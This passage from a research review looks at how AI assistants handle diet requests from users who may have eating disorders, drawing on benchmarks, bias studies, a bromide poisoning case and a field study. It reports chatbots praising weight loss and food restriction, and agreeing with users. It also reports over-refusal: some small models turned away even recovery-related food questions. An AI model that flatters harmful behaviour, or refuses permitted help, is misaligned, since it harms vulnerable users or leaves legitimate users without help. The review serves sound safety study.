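For each of the seven risks, an answer gets 2 points if Claude grades it low risk, 1 if medium and 0 if high. The safety score is the total divided by the maximum of 14:

Safety score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) ÷ 14

An answer with four low grades, two medium and one high scores 10 points, or 71%. Moving one grade by one step, such as from high to medium, changes the score by about 7 percentage points.

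To get a low-risk grade for general diet advice, a model must leave out harmful content, decline to give personal targets or plans, and warn that general guidance may not suit this user. Generic guidance counts as medium risk, or as high risk if the user has shown signs of disordered eating. A model that wrote a generous meal plan for someone trying to eat regularly again could therefore get the worst grade, even though regular planned meals are part of treatment.

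The score also weights all seven risks equally. An answer that explained how to purge but was otherwise low risk would score 86%, above the average of all three models, while a bland answer that was medium risk throughout would score 50% without containing anything dangerous. The score therefore reflects a model's general caution but is a poor guide to how often it gives dangerous answers.

Wang and colleagues told the models to keep their answers under 150 words. That left little room to answer the question, acknowledge the user's feelings and explain why a number might not apply, so the models might have scored better with more space.

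### What an explicit signal changed

| Comparison | Difference in safety score | Equivalent in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Any description, compared with none | 6 to 8 points safer | About one step on one risk |
| Description with an explicit signal | 10 to 14 points safer | One and a half to two steps |
| Low BMI, compared with high BMI | About 15 points safer (Gemma, GLM), 25 (Qwen) | Two to three and a half steps |
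| Female, compared with male | Generally under 5 points safer | Less than one step |
| White, compared with Black or Asian | Generally under 5 points safer | Less than one step |

High-risk grades were about twice as common when the models saw only the question. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models often fail to respond to implicit signals, since every question came from an eating disorder forum.

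Most of the improvement seems to come from the explicit signals. If descriptions raised the score by 6 to 8 points on average, and the 70% with an explicit signal raised it by 10 to 14, the remaining 30% probably added nothing or made the answers slightly less safe. Knowing more about a user did not help much unless the user mentioned an eating disorder, which many people who have one never do.

The models refused only 0.04% of the time, so the safer scores came from changes in what the answers contained. By contrast, the small models that Pucci and colleagues tested refused most requests that combined an eating disorder with a risky question.

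The choice of model mattered about as much as what the user revealed. With descriptions, GLM averaged 82.8% on safety, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Even with a description, Qwen's answers were less safe than the other two models' answers without one. Model size explains little of the difference. GLM is about 25 times larger than Gemma but scored about 3 points higher, while Gemma scored about 12 points higher than Qwen, which is similar in size.

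Without a description, the models did worst on general advice and on encouraging disordered behaviours, and best on concealment. But few people may have asked for help hiding anything, and if so, the good concealment score would be weak evidence of how the models handle such requests.

Models did worse on one measure, avoiding narrow views of eating disorders, when they saw a description. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became more cautious but didn't correct misconceptions in the question. The grading rules may also contribute, because they penalise a model for overlooking an eating disorder in someone who doesn't fit the stereotype, and questions without a description often don't mention such a person.

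These results don't show whether a model missed an implicit signal or detected it and answered the question anyway. The second is quite possible, because developers train assistants to be helpful. Developers would fix the first problem by making the model better at recognising signals, but to fix the second they would have to change what it treats as a helpful answer.

### How well the automated judge did

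To check Claude's grading, a clinician graded the three models' answers to 30 of the questions, without descriptions. Claude and the clinician gave the same grade in 74% of 628 comparisons. Claude rated the risk lower in 18% and higher in 7%. Agreement beyond chance was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, which is good by the usual convention. This measure gives larger disagreements more weight.

If every disagreement were by one step, Claude's scores would be about 5 or 6 points too high on average. Underrating was most common for concealment, where Claude's grade was too low in a quarter of comparisons. The models scored best on concealment, so their best result is also one of the least reliable.

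Claude's leniency as a judge would not affect the comparisons between users if it were the same for all of them. Nobody tested whether it was the same for thin and heavy users, or for women and men, because the clinician checked only answers to questions without descriptions of the user. The clinician also didn't see the original posts, although the grading rules depend on what the user has revealed. This may explain some of the disagreement, but with only one clinician it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement reflects personal judgement.

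### Body size, gender and race

The gap between low-BMI and high-BMI users is the largest in the study, but part of it is reasonable. The low-BMI users were already underweight and wanted to lose more weight, which is itself a warning sign that would worry a doctor. The high-BMI users had obesity, and their goal weight was usually still above the healthy range. Many doctors would consider that goal sensible if they knew nothing else about the person.

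But the models also had other information, since the questions came from an eating disorder forum and most of the descriptions mentioned an eating disorder. A heavier person who describes a relapse may well have atypical anorexia, and advice on losing weight could do them serious harm. Sharon Maxwell, who publicised Tessa's weight-loss advice, was one of the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed. She said advice to lose weight had allowed her to go undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years.

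The grading rules could also widen the gap, since one way of overlooking a heavier user doesn't apply to a user who fits the stereotype. But this affects only one risk, worth at most 14 points, so it can't explain Qwen's 25-point gap. It could explain most of the gap for the other two models only if they got the worst grade on that risk with nearly every heavier user and the best with nearly every thin user.

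The differences by gender and race are much smaller. They are statistically significant because Wang and colleagues compared so many matched answers, and they nearly always went in the same direction in all three models. They fit the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, white women, but an individual user would probably not notice a difference of less than one step on one of seven risks.

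Another study of bias found a different pattern. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 patient descriptions that differed in race, gender, age and other details but had matching symptoms. They asked ten versions of five families of models for a diagnosis. When the symptoms clearly indicated anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. Bias appeared when the symptoms were ambiguous:

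- Models were less likely to diagnose anorexia in women than in men (odds ratio 0.43). If they diagnosed it in 30% of the men, for example, they would have done so in about 16% of the women.
- Asian patients were more likely than White patients to get a diagnosis of anorexia (odds ratio 2.88).
- Black patients were much more likely than White patients to get a diagnosis of depression (odds ratio 6.09), and Latino and Latina patients more likely still (9.57).

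The first two results are the opposite of what the stereotype predicts. In the test by Wang and colleagues, women got slightly more careful answers than men, and White users got more careful answers than Asian users. The studies used different models and tasks, and a model that answers someone's diet question carefully won't necessarily be quick to diagnose that person. The safest conclusion is that irrelevant details can change how models respond, but the direction depends on the task.

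*Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (2025) found a gender bias in ChatGPT-4's ratings of patients' mental health but not in its ratings of their eating disorder symptoms. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues took 30 published cases of anorexia or bulimia and rewrote each one with a male or female patient and a male or female partner. ChatGPT-4 completed the EDE-Q as a psychologist rating the patient. The average score was 5.65 for men and 5.61 for women, and the partner's gender made no difference either. But ChatGPT-4 rated almost everyone near the questionnaire's maximum of 6, which would have made a bias hard to detect. On a quality-of-life questionnaire, it gave men lower mental health scores than women (12.8 and 15.1 on average). Schnepper and colleagues say that no real-world evidence supports this difference.

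### Recognising a disorder when asked

Models do much better when someone asks them directly what is wrong. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.4 on a description of a person with symptoms of anorexia or atypical anorexia. The researchers ran the description 20 times at each of three body weights and compared the answers with those clinicians had given in published research.

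| Weight in the description | Identified an eating disorder: ChatGPT | Identified an eating disorder: clinicians | Recommended specialist treatment: ChatGPT | Recommended specialist treatment: clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% | 100% | 35% |
| Average | 100% | 21% | 100% | 19% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% | 100% | 17% |

Clinicians were about a third as likely to identify the disorder in the heavier person as in the thin one. ChatGPT missed the disorder in only two of 20 runs at the higher weight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT also identified binge eating disorder in all 20 runs of a second case, compared with 59% of members of the public. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 produced similar results.

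These figures cover only two cases. Running the same description 20 times shows that a model is consistent, but not that it would recognise 20 different patients. The cases, or discussions of them, may also have been in the models' training data, since the human answers were already published.

Both people in the descriptions had an eating disorder, so a model that diagnosed one in everybody would have scored perfectly. Wang and colleagues' questions have the same limitation, because they all came from an eating disorder forum. Neither test can measure how often a model would mistake an ordinary dieter for someone with an eating disorder, which is the main drawback of making assistants quicker to identify one.

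Even so, the contrast with the forum questions is striking, especially for heavier people. The simplest explanation is again that naming a disorder when asked differs from detecting one in a request for a diet. The writer of a case description has already picked out the relevant symptoms, and the question at the end prompts the model to look for a problem. A model that can state that heavier people develop restrictive eating disorders may still not check for one when a heavier user asks how to lose weight.

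People make the same kind of mistake. A doctor who would spot an eating disorder in an exam question may miss it in a patient who has come about a sore knee. But the comparison is limited because a doctor can ask the patient follow-up questions and examine them, which isn't possible with a written description.

Researchers could give a model the same forum question in two separate conversations, asking it to answer the question in one and to judge whether the writer might have an eating disorder in the other. If the model recognised the risk when asked about it but did not address it when answering the question, its developers would know that it already had the necessary knowledge.

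### Longer conversations

Wang and colleagues tested a single question and answer, although people often talk to assistants for much longer. A long conversation can reveal more about the user but also gives the user more chances to steer the model. The mPACT benchmark covers long conversations. Its developer, mpathic, is an American company that tests and helps improve AI models.

mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) describes a test in which licensed clinicians wrote the conversations and trained clinicians graded the replies. They assessed whether the model detected the risk, whether it interpreted the risk correctly and how good its response was. More dangerous situations counted for more in the scoring. The eating disorder conversations ranged from mild symptoms to serious illness, and the users often presented their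 behaviour as dieting, discipline, fitness or improving their health.

All the models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. They missed more of the subtle signs, and mpathic says they were also worse at avoiding harmful responses. According to GeekWire, their eating disorder scores clustered around a neutral midpoint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall and was harmful least often. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled serious cases better than subtle ones. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but was also the most likely to give harmful information. Stamatis and colleagues also found a high rate of harmful answers from GPT-5.2.

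In one conversation, a user mentioned a sign of disordered eating in passing, and the model complimented her on it. A filter for openly dangerous requests would probably miss this, because the user didn't ask for anything dangerous.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* quotes Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, who says that advice tends to get worse as conversations go on. She attributes this partly to training that makes models tend to agree with the user. If she is right, single-question tests overstate how safe assistants are in long conversations.

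AI companies pay mpathic to improve their models, and its clients may include some of the companies whose models it tested. Mpathic says it applies the same standards to everyone. Its interests could bias the results in either direction, because it would not want to embarrass a client but benefits when tests show that models need more work. Grading by clinicians makes the results more credible than an automated score would, but a ranking doesn't show how often even the best model gives a harmful answer.

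The agreement between mPACT and Wang and colleagues is also less independent than it seems. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, was one of the 15 experts behind the list of risks, a co-author of *Safer for Whom?* and one of the psychologists who publicly endorsed mPACT. Her involvement is reasonable, since few people know as much about chatbots and eating disorders. But the three projects probably rest on many of the same assumptions about what counts as harm, and none measured what happened to users.

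### Developers' own tests

AI companies test their models before release and publish many of the results in reports called system cards. These results are often more current than outside studies, which often appear after the model they tested has been replaced. But the companies choose the questions and grade their own models.

Anthropic introduced a separate test for disordered eating with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of that model's system card. The model gave harmless responses about as often as earlier models did, and it refused 0.01% of harmless requests.

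The low refusal rate benefits people with ordinary questions about food, but a test that divides requests into harmful and harmless can miss the problem that Wang and colleagues studied. A request for a moderate weight-loss plan looks harmless, so a model would pass by writing one, although whether it should do so depends on the user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm. Across all the sensitive topics it covers, the new model gave undesirable answers to openly harmful single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The model did better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, so it may be less careful in other companies' apps that leave them out.

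When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it described its new mental health test as covering signs of delusions, psychosis and mania, and another test as covering emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Neither description mentions eating disorders. The company has released several models since and may have added a test that covers them.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, found a similar imbalance in the same month when it tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI respond to teenagers with mental health problems. The assistants had become much better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but the organisation judged them unsafe across the wider range of conditions that affect young people, including eating disorders. Companies had concentrated on suicide, where the danger is immediate and the user often states it outright.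 A teenager with an eating disorder may ask for a healthier lunch without mentioning the disorder.

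## Reports from real use of assistants

None of these tests involved a person with an eating disorder receiving an assistant's answer and deciding what to do with it. Researchers know much less about what happens when someone does. The evidence consists of clinicians' impressions, one well-known poisoning, surveys of young people and a ten-day study of 26 women. Hardly any of it can show whether diet advice makes an eating disorder worse.

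### Clinicians' accounts

In 2026, treatment providers began to warn publicly that patients were using chatbots in ways that supported their illness. Castle Craig's *AI tools are reinforcing eating disorder behaviours in vulnerable women*, a July press release from a private clinic in Scotland, describes a growing number of women arriving with disordered behaviours that AI tools had reinforced. An unnamed clinician there said the problem had escalated significantly in six months, and described chatbots responding to unhealthy ideas with "oh, great idea, try this". In Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (2026), psychologists in the United States give a similar warning about children who use a chatbot as a "secret eating disorder coach".

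Clinicians are well placed to notice such a pattern because they know the patient's history, can ask to see the conversations, and can compare the dates with records of weight and symptoms. A clinician who did this could establish the advice and action links for one patient and provide some evidence on the outcome link. In its account, Castle Craig doesn't give the number of patients, quote any conversations or explain how staff decided that a chatbot had reinforced the behaviour. The patients might have been getting worse anyway.

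Clinics would see more patients who mention an assistant as use grows, even if assistants did no harm. Suppose a clinic admits 200 people a year, and the share of people their age who ask an assistant about food rises from 10% to 20%. If patients used assistants at the same rate as their peers, the number who mention one would double from 20 to 40. The true numbers would probably be higher, because people with eating disorders think about food more than most people do and have more reason to ask. Clinic staff would also rarely meet users who followed the same advice and came to no harm.

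Castle Craig sells treatment and used the press release to call for regulation, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Its clinician's claim that AI won't suggest that a user might have an eating disorder is also too strong. Even the harmful text answers in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2023 test nearly always advised the user to see a professional.

A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) tries to explain what clinicians describe. Chatbots are always available and nearly always agreeable, which helps with some problems but can validate a patient's distorted view of their body. They were also trained on both scientific articles and promotional material from the diet industry. Both points are plausible explanations of how harm could happen, though neither shows how often it does. The first fits mpathic's finding that a model complimented a user on a sign of disordered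 eating.

Rebecca Raeside, who studies young people's health at the University of Sydney, describes more sceptical users. She said that the young people she works with know the limits of chatbots and often combine the answers with other information, according to Burton's *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*. Like Castle Craig's account, this is one professional's impression, but it concerns young people in general, and someone who wants permission to eat less may read the answers less critically.

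### The bromide case

The best-known injury linked to an assistant's diet advice was unrelated to losing weight. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who was worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride). He asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, and then replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months. He had bought the sodium bromide online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

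Bromide, once a common sedative, builds up in the body, and long exposure can cause bromism, a form of poisoning with psychiatric symptoms. Doctors now rarely see bromism, but BOOM reports that it was once linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions.

Dolan's *His psychosis was a mystery* (2025) reports that the man came to a hospital in Seattle convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, his physical examination was normal, and he didn't at first mention taking any medicines or supplements. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which reproduces part of the case report, gives his chloride level as 126 millimoles per litre, above the normal range of 98 to 108, and his anion gap as −21.

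The anion gap is a routine check on whether the main salts in the blood add up:

Anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate)

It is normally a small positive number. The man's bicarbonate was 36, so his sodium must have been about 141, which is normal. His chloride reading was the odd one. Many laboratory machines count bromide as chloride, so someone with a lot of bromide in their blood can appear to have more chloride than is chemically plausible.

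According to a later article in Psychiatric Times (2025), the results suggested bromism only once doctors learned how long he had been exposed to bromide. By then he was having visual and auditory hallucinations. Staff consulted poison control centres and, because of his behaviour, held him involuntarily in a psychiatric ward. Bromism is reversible once the person stops taking bromide.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning. That makes his account credible but doesn't confirm it. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, and his question may have sounded like one about chemistry. ChatGPT may also have given a warning that he ignored.

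It is therefore uncertain whether the assistant advised him to take bromide. There is much stronger evidence that he took it, because he said so and a blood test confirmed it, and that it made him ill, because only bromide causes bromism. He might still have found the idea of taking it elsewhere. No blood test can show what caused an eating disorder, which usually has several causes and develops over months. The case shows that someone can come to serious harm by acting on what they take to be an assistant's diet advice, but it doesn't show that such advice can cause or worsen an eating disorder.

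If ChatGPT answered the man as it answered his doctors, it didn't question why anyone would want to avoid chloride, just as the assistants in the meal-plan tests planned weight loss for teenagers who didn't need it. In response to the case, OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, which state that its products are not for diagnosing or treating illness. Someone changing what they eat may not think of that as treatment. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later retelling, adds that OpenAI said in 2025 that it was training its products to encourage users to seek professional advice.

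No published case report appears to describe an eating disorder that began or got worse after an assistant's diet advice. In a September 2026 review of research on AI and adolescent mental health, Nagata and colleagues discuss documented cases of psychosis, in which chatbots seemed to trigger new symptoms or strengthen existing ones. In their section on eating disorders, they cite surveys and a test of chatbots' answers, but no cases.

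A good case report would be easier to produce about advice from an assistant than about advice from a magazine or a friend, because the conversation usually leaves a dated record. A clinician could compare that record with the patient's weight and symptoms before and after each piece of advice. One such report would not show how common the harm is, but it could show all three links in a single person far better than the accounts clinics have released.

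### Surveys of young users

The main survey figures on young people's use of AI assistants concern emotional support, not diet. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025. About 13% had asked generative AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and two-thirds of those did so at least monthly. Among 18- to 21-year-olds, 22% had asked, though only 147 people in that age group took part.

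The share has probably grown since. Nagata and colleagues cite a later estimate of nearly one in five adolescents, although the two surveys may have asked different questions. Nagata and colleagues also report that about a third of 4- to 17-year-olds use generative AI every day.

There are no good figures on how many people with eating disorder symptoms ask an assistant about food. McBain and colleagues did not ask about diagnosed illness or the subject of the advice. The 13% in their survey who had turned to AI when upset represent about 5.4 million young Americans. If 2.5% of them had an eating disorder, the rate that Ridout and colleagues found among 16- to 24-year-olds in England, that would be about 135,000 people. The confidence interval around the English rate gives a range of roughly 43,000 to 400,000. The real number could be higher still, since people with eating disorders are often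 anxious or depressed and may be more likely to ask AI for advice.

That estimate covers how many vulnerable people use AI for support, not how many it harms. McBain and colleagues' survey found that 93% of users considered the advice somewhat or very helpful, but this does not measure harm either. Some users of calorie-tracking apps were also satisfied with an app that was helping them restrict.

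Two surveys come closer to the subject by linking AI to body image. Nagata and colleagues report that young people in Mexico who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies. They also report that, among 600 students in Pakistan, those who saw more AI-generated content were less satisfied with their bodies. The Mexican study was about AI-generated pictures of oneself, and the Pakistani study was about social comparison with AI-generated content. Neither tested the effect of asking for a meal plan, and both are cross-sectional, so the dissatisfaction may have come first.

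The little evidence on timing suggests that distress often comes first. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study covered AI in general, and depending on AI is different from taking its advice. Still, the finding points to the same selection problem as the surveys of app users.

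Reasons for use matter here too, as they did with calorie-tracking apps. In another study that Nagata and colleagues cite, young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it for learning were less so. A survey that measured only hours of use would mix the two groups. A survey on diet advice would need to separate people who want a quick dinner from people who check every meal with an assistant.

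Researchers could also ask users directly whether a chatbot has given them harmful advice. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. A similar question about skipping meals or losing weight would at least show how often young people believe they have received such advice. It would have the same weakness as Levinson and colleagues' survey of MyFitnessPal users, because people may misremember what a chatbot wrote or not recognise bad advice.

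### A ten-day field study

*Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the only study that recorded real conversations with people who had eating disorders, and its most important finding is that users failed to recognise bad advice. The participants were 26 women aged 18 to 38, recruited from online support communities. Sixteen said they had bulimia, six binge eating disorder and four anorexia, and half had a formal diagnosis. The participants' average EDE-Q score was 4.33, slightly above the usual average for patients.

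For ten days they could talk as much as they liked to WellnessBot, a purpose-built chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It worked like this:

1. Before starting, each woman wrote a plan with her goals, her early warning signs and ways of coping that she had used or wanted to try. The researchers checked the plans and asked for changes. One woman removed the goal of losing weight.
2. When she sent a message, a second model checked it for her warning signs and for references to earlier conversations.
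3. If it found any, the software retrieved her coping strategies or the relevant conversation. GPT-4 then wrote a reply using this material and her profile.
4. At nine each evening, the chatbot asked about her progress, unless they had already been talking.

WellnessBot therefore had far more information about its users than an assistant usually does. Its instructions were to support people with eating disorders, and it had each woman's list of triggers. The women sent 1,477 messages in total, an average of about six per person per day, though three was typical.

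Of the 25 participants who rated the chatbot, 20 considered it helpful or very helpful for their recovery, and 22 wanted to keep using one like it. Many found it easier to talk about their eating without a person there to judge them. One woman, who had thought of bingeing and vomiting as ways to relieve stress, said the conversations made her realise how these behaviours were affecting her relationships. Another, who had anorexia, talked to her husband after the chatbot suggested it. He offered to help and looked into hospital treatment.

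Choi and colleagues also read all the conversations and found replies that could make an eating disorder worse. The table describes some of the replies about food and weight.

| What WellnessBot did | The researchers' concern |
|---|---|
| Congratulated a woman whose weight had fallen after she cut back on bread and snacks, and encouraged her to continue | It treated weight loss as a measure of success |
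| Recommended a snack because it was low in calories, and singled out a cookie as the one food in her breakfast that was not nutritious | It encouraged a focus on calories and a division of food into good and bad |
| Called eating only meat a good habit | It could worsen restrictive or unbalanced eating |
| Praised a woman with anorexia for resisting snacks she wanted | It rewarded restriction |

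The woman in the last row, whose husband looked into hospital treatment, also said the chatbot had helped her decide to eat more and feel less guilty. A single helpfulness rating could not capture both effects, and nobody knows which was larger.

In these examples, the user usually described a restriction as an achievement or a struggle, and the chatbot responded with encouragement. None of the users had asked for a diet, so a filter that looked only for requests for calorie targets or meal plans would have missed all four examples. Telling the model that the user has an eating disorder is evidently not enough to prevent such responses either, at least with the 2023 version of GPT-4 that Choi and colleagues used. Newer models may handle these messages better, but mpathic's clinicians found similar mistakes in some of them.

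Choi and colleagues write that the chatbot did some of these things "often", but they don't count them, so the study has no usable rate of bad replies. They also don't report having clinicians rate the replies. Some of their judgements are open to dispute. For example, they criticise a reply that described "extreme hunger" as a treatment strategy, when it is something people can experience after severe restriction. The reply was wrong about the term, but it encouraged the woman to eat without limits rather than diet.

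### How much the women trusted it

None of the 26 women reported any harm, and none questioned an answer, either during the conversations or in the interviews afterwards. The researchers had warned them beforehand that the chatbot could give harmful advice and had asked them to judge its replies critically. They had also introduced it as a mentor, not an expert, but nine women saw it as a professional, such as a counsellor. One pictured it as a teacher who was naturally thin and in control of her eating.

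Many of the women trusted the chatbot because they knew that AI learns from large amounts of data and assumed that the data were reliable. One believed that its advice must include the experience of people who had recovered. Another searched Google less because she found the chatbot's answers more complete. Raeside, by contrast, describes teenagers who check what they read, but these women were older and ill, and the fact that a university ran their study may have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

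Users are more likely to act on advice they trust, and some did. One woman avoided a grocery shop on her way home after the chatbot reminded her that she often binged after going there. Most of the paper's examples are of actions the women considered helpful. Nobody checked whether the woman whose weight loss earned praise went on to eat less because of the praise.

This was partly a result of how the study was designed. Two of the researchers read the conversations every day, but they planned to intervene only if the chatbot wrote something life-threatening or encouraged self-harm, which it never did. They left other bad replies uncorrected to see how the women reacted, and waited until the final interviews to tell them about the mistakes. This let the researchers see how readily the women accepted bad advice, but it also left ill people with that advice for up to ten days.

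The study provides little evidence about the link to outcomes. After ten days, the women on average felt that their illness was less threatening, had more confidence in treatment and were less concerned about the illness, though the drop in concern was of borderline significance (p = 0.05). There was no control group, so the changes could have come from taking part, from writing the plan or from being paid to reflect on recovery. Less concern may not be a good sign either, because a person with anorexia may worry less when she is recovering or when something has reassured her that restricting is fine.

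Choi and colleagues report EDE-Q scores from before the study but not after it. A second score would have been hard to interpret anyway, because 18 of the 28 days it covered would have been before the first conversation.

### Why no rate of harm follows

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people received the advice and how many of them were harmed. Clinics have reported neither number. The bromide case describes one injured person, who did not have an eating disorder, and the number of people who asked ChatGPT about food is unknown. The surveys count users but do not measure harm.

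Only Choi and colleagues observed a known number of vulnerable people, 26 women. Even if none of them had come to harm, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. That limit would also depend on detecting harm reliably, and the women's own reports were not a reliable measure because they didn't notice the replies that worried the researchers. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a chatbot can encourage restrictive eating in people it has been told are ill, and that they may not object.

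Clinics could improve on this cheaply by asking every new patient whether they had used an assistant for diet advice before their symptoms began, and putting the same question to people of the same age without an eating disorder. If 33% of patients and 20% of the comparison group said yes, the odds ratio would be about 2. Some or all of that difference could come from selection, as with calorie-tracking apps. A stronger study would recruit people when they first ask an assistant for a diet, collect their conversations with their consent, and measure their symptoms every month.

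## Ways an assistant could answer, and what each costs

No published trial appears to have given vulnerable users different answers to the same diet request and then measured their symptoms. These requests have to be answered now, so developers must decide how assistants respond based on indirect evidence. Their choice also affects the much larger number of people who just want to lose some weight.

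Consider the message "Write me a seven-day meal plan so I can lose 5 kilos". Three women send it, each at the start of a new conversation:

- Dana, 52, has obesity and type 2 diabetes, and her doctor has advised her to lose weight.
- Ruth, 27, recovered from anorexia three years ago and has a healthy weight.
- Mia, 22, has been eating less and less for months and has told nobody.

The assistant receives the same words from all three.

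| Option | What the assistant sends | Probably worst served |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as asked | Seven days of meals with a daily calorie target | Mia and Ruth |
| Refuse | A statement that it can't help with weight loss, and advice to see a professional | Dana |
| Add a warning | The same plan and target, with a note about eating disorders | Mia and Ruth |
| Ask first | A question about health and history, then a reply that depends on the answer | Mia, if she hides her symptoms |
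| Leave out figures | Seven days of ordinary meals, with no calories or target | Dana, if she needs amounts |
| Set a minimum | The plan, unless it provides too little energy | Mia and Ruth, if the plan passes |
| Stricter defaults for minors | The plan, because all three are adults | Mia and Ruth |

### Answering, refusing or adding a warning

A direct answer suits Dana best. When people with a high body weight dieted under supervision, their eating disorder symptoms fell on average. Dana would have no supervision, but a moderate plan is probably still better for her than nothing. The same plan would give Mia a new target. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft told Winecoff and Klyman that a chatbot's answer might be correct for the general population and "just wrong for this population".

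The risk may also grow over several answers. Winecoff and Klyman warn that ordinary diet advice can prompt thoughts that lead a vulnerable user to ask for something more extreme, and that assistants with a memory of earlier conversations may adapt to the change. They did not test this. If they are right, a developer that checks each answer separately could approve every answer in a conversation that becomes dangerous.

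Refusing gives Mia no advice to follow, but she can send the same request to another assistant or install a calorie-tracking app. Similarly, when Instagram blocked searches for certain hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users got around the block by altering the spellings. Winecoff and Klyman report that the people who adopted the new spellings took part more and endorsed the material more. The block may not have caused that, since the most committed users had the most reason to get around it.

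Refusal can also hurt people who are trying to get better. Winecoff and Klyman describe research on social media users who had posts about eating disorders removed by moderators, including posts meant to support recovery. These users felt cut off from their community and less in control, which can make recovery harder. An assistant might reasonably decline to write Ruth a weight-loss plan. But if it refused every question about food from someone who mentioned anorexia, it would also turn her away when she wanted help eating regular meals. One of the small models that Pucci and colleagues tested did almost exactly this.

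A warning takes Dana a few seconds to read and might prompt Ruth to think again, but the assistant still provides the plan. Some users of calorie-tracking apps found cautions motivating. Winecoff and Klyman write that people with eating disorders often process information in a biased way, so they may not read a disclaimer as its developer intended.

An assistant's wording may matter. *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Sharp, 2025) draws on experience of designing chatbots with people who have had eating disorders. These users thought a chatbot sounded insincere when it claimed to know how they felt. They preferred facts in a validating tone, such as an acknowledgement that many people find it hard to seek help. Sharp receives money from licensing chatbots to non-profit organisations, but this advice is easy to follow and applies to any product. Nobody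 has tested whether a better-worded warning changes what a user does with the meal plan that follows it.

### Asking a question first

An assistant could ask all three women whether anything about their health or their history with food should affect the plan. Ruth might mention her anorexia. Dana might mention her diabetes, which matters because eating much less can cause dangerously low blood sugar in people who take insulin or certain tablets. Asking delays the plan for all three women, but it could help Dana as well as Ruth.

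Clinicians who advised Pucci and colleagues also favoured some kind of dialogue. They suggested interrupting impulsive requests with short pauses and reflective questions, such as whether the user is sure they want to know something. Savannah Erwin told Winecoff and Klyman that a clinician whose patient asks why they need so many calories might observe that the patient seems unsure how to nourish themselves, then ask, "What does it mean to give yourself nourishment?" That could help a patient who knows and trusts the clinician, but it would baffle Dana, who wanted a shopping list.

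Asking works only if the user answers truthfully, and Mia may not. She might not think of herself as ill, or she might guess that she won't get the plan if she says yes. The clinicians told Pucci and colleagues that people with eating disorders may hide symptoms or word a request strategically. Strategic wording worked on Qwen, which complied much more often when the user claimed to be a doctor specialising in eating disorders or to have a specialist's approval, though Gemma kept refusing. A user's claim that a dietitian has approved a diet is therefore weak evidence that one has.

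The assistant also has to interpret the reply correctly. Pucci and colleagues' clinicians contrast staying at home because of sadness with staying at home as self-punishment for eating. While building the original Tessa, Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had the chatbot ask users what they appreciated about themselves and praise whatever they wrote. Some users replied that they liked being able to see their bones. The team noticed because clinicians were reading the conversations, and rewrote the script. A language model can respond more flexibly than a script, but it can also agree with such an answer.

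Privacy is another concern. Linardon points out that users may disclose sensitive information without knowing how a company stores or shares it. An open question reduces this problem because Ruth can say she would rather avoid calorie figures, without explaining why.

### Leaving out figures or setting a minimum

The assistant can give Mia a meal plan without calorie figures, so that she has no number to stay under. It could list porridge with fruit and nuts, a chicken sandwich, and a bean stew with rice, all in ordinary portions. Therapists who use enhanced CBT leave calories out of food records for a similar reason, and the menu experiment by Haynos and Roberto gives some evidence that calorie figures change what women with symptoms of an eating disorder choose.

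Pucci and colleagues found that models used more numbers and more restrictive language when the request included a calorie figure. A safer meal plan needs to leave out the numbers and also provide enough food, rather than tiny meals or low-calorie substitutes.

Dana may lose little from this. MyFitnessPal didn't clearly help people lose weight in Jospe and colleagues' trial, though participants hardly used it, and some people do find a calorie target useful. An assistant could give Dana the figures if she asked for them and nothing in the conversation suggested a problem. Mia could ask too, so this approach mainly protects people who wouldn't have looked for a number.

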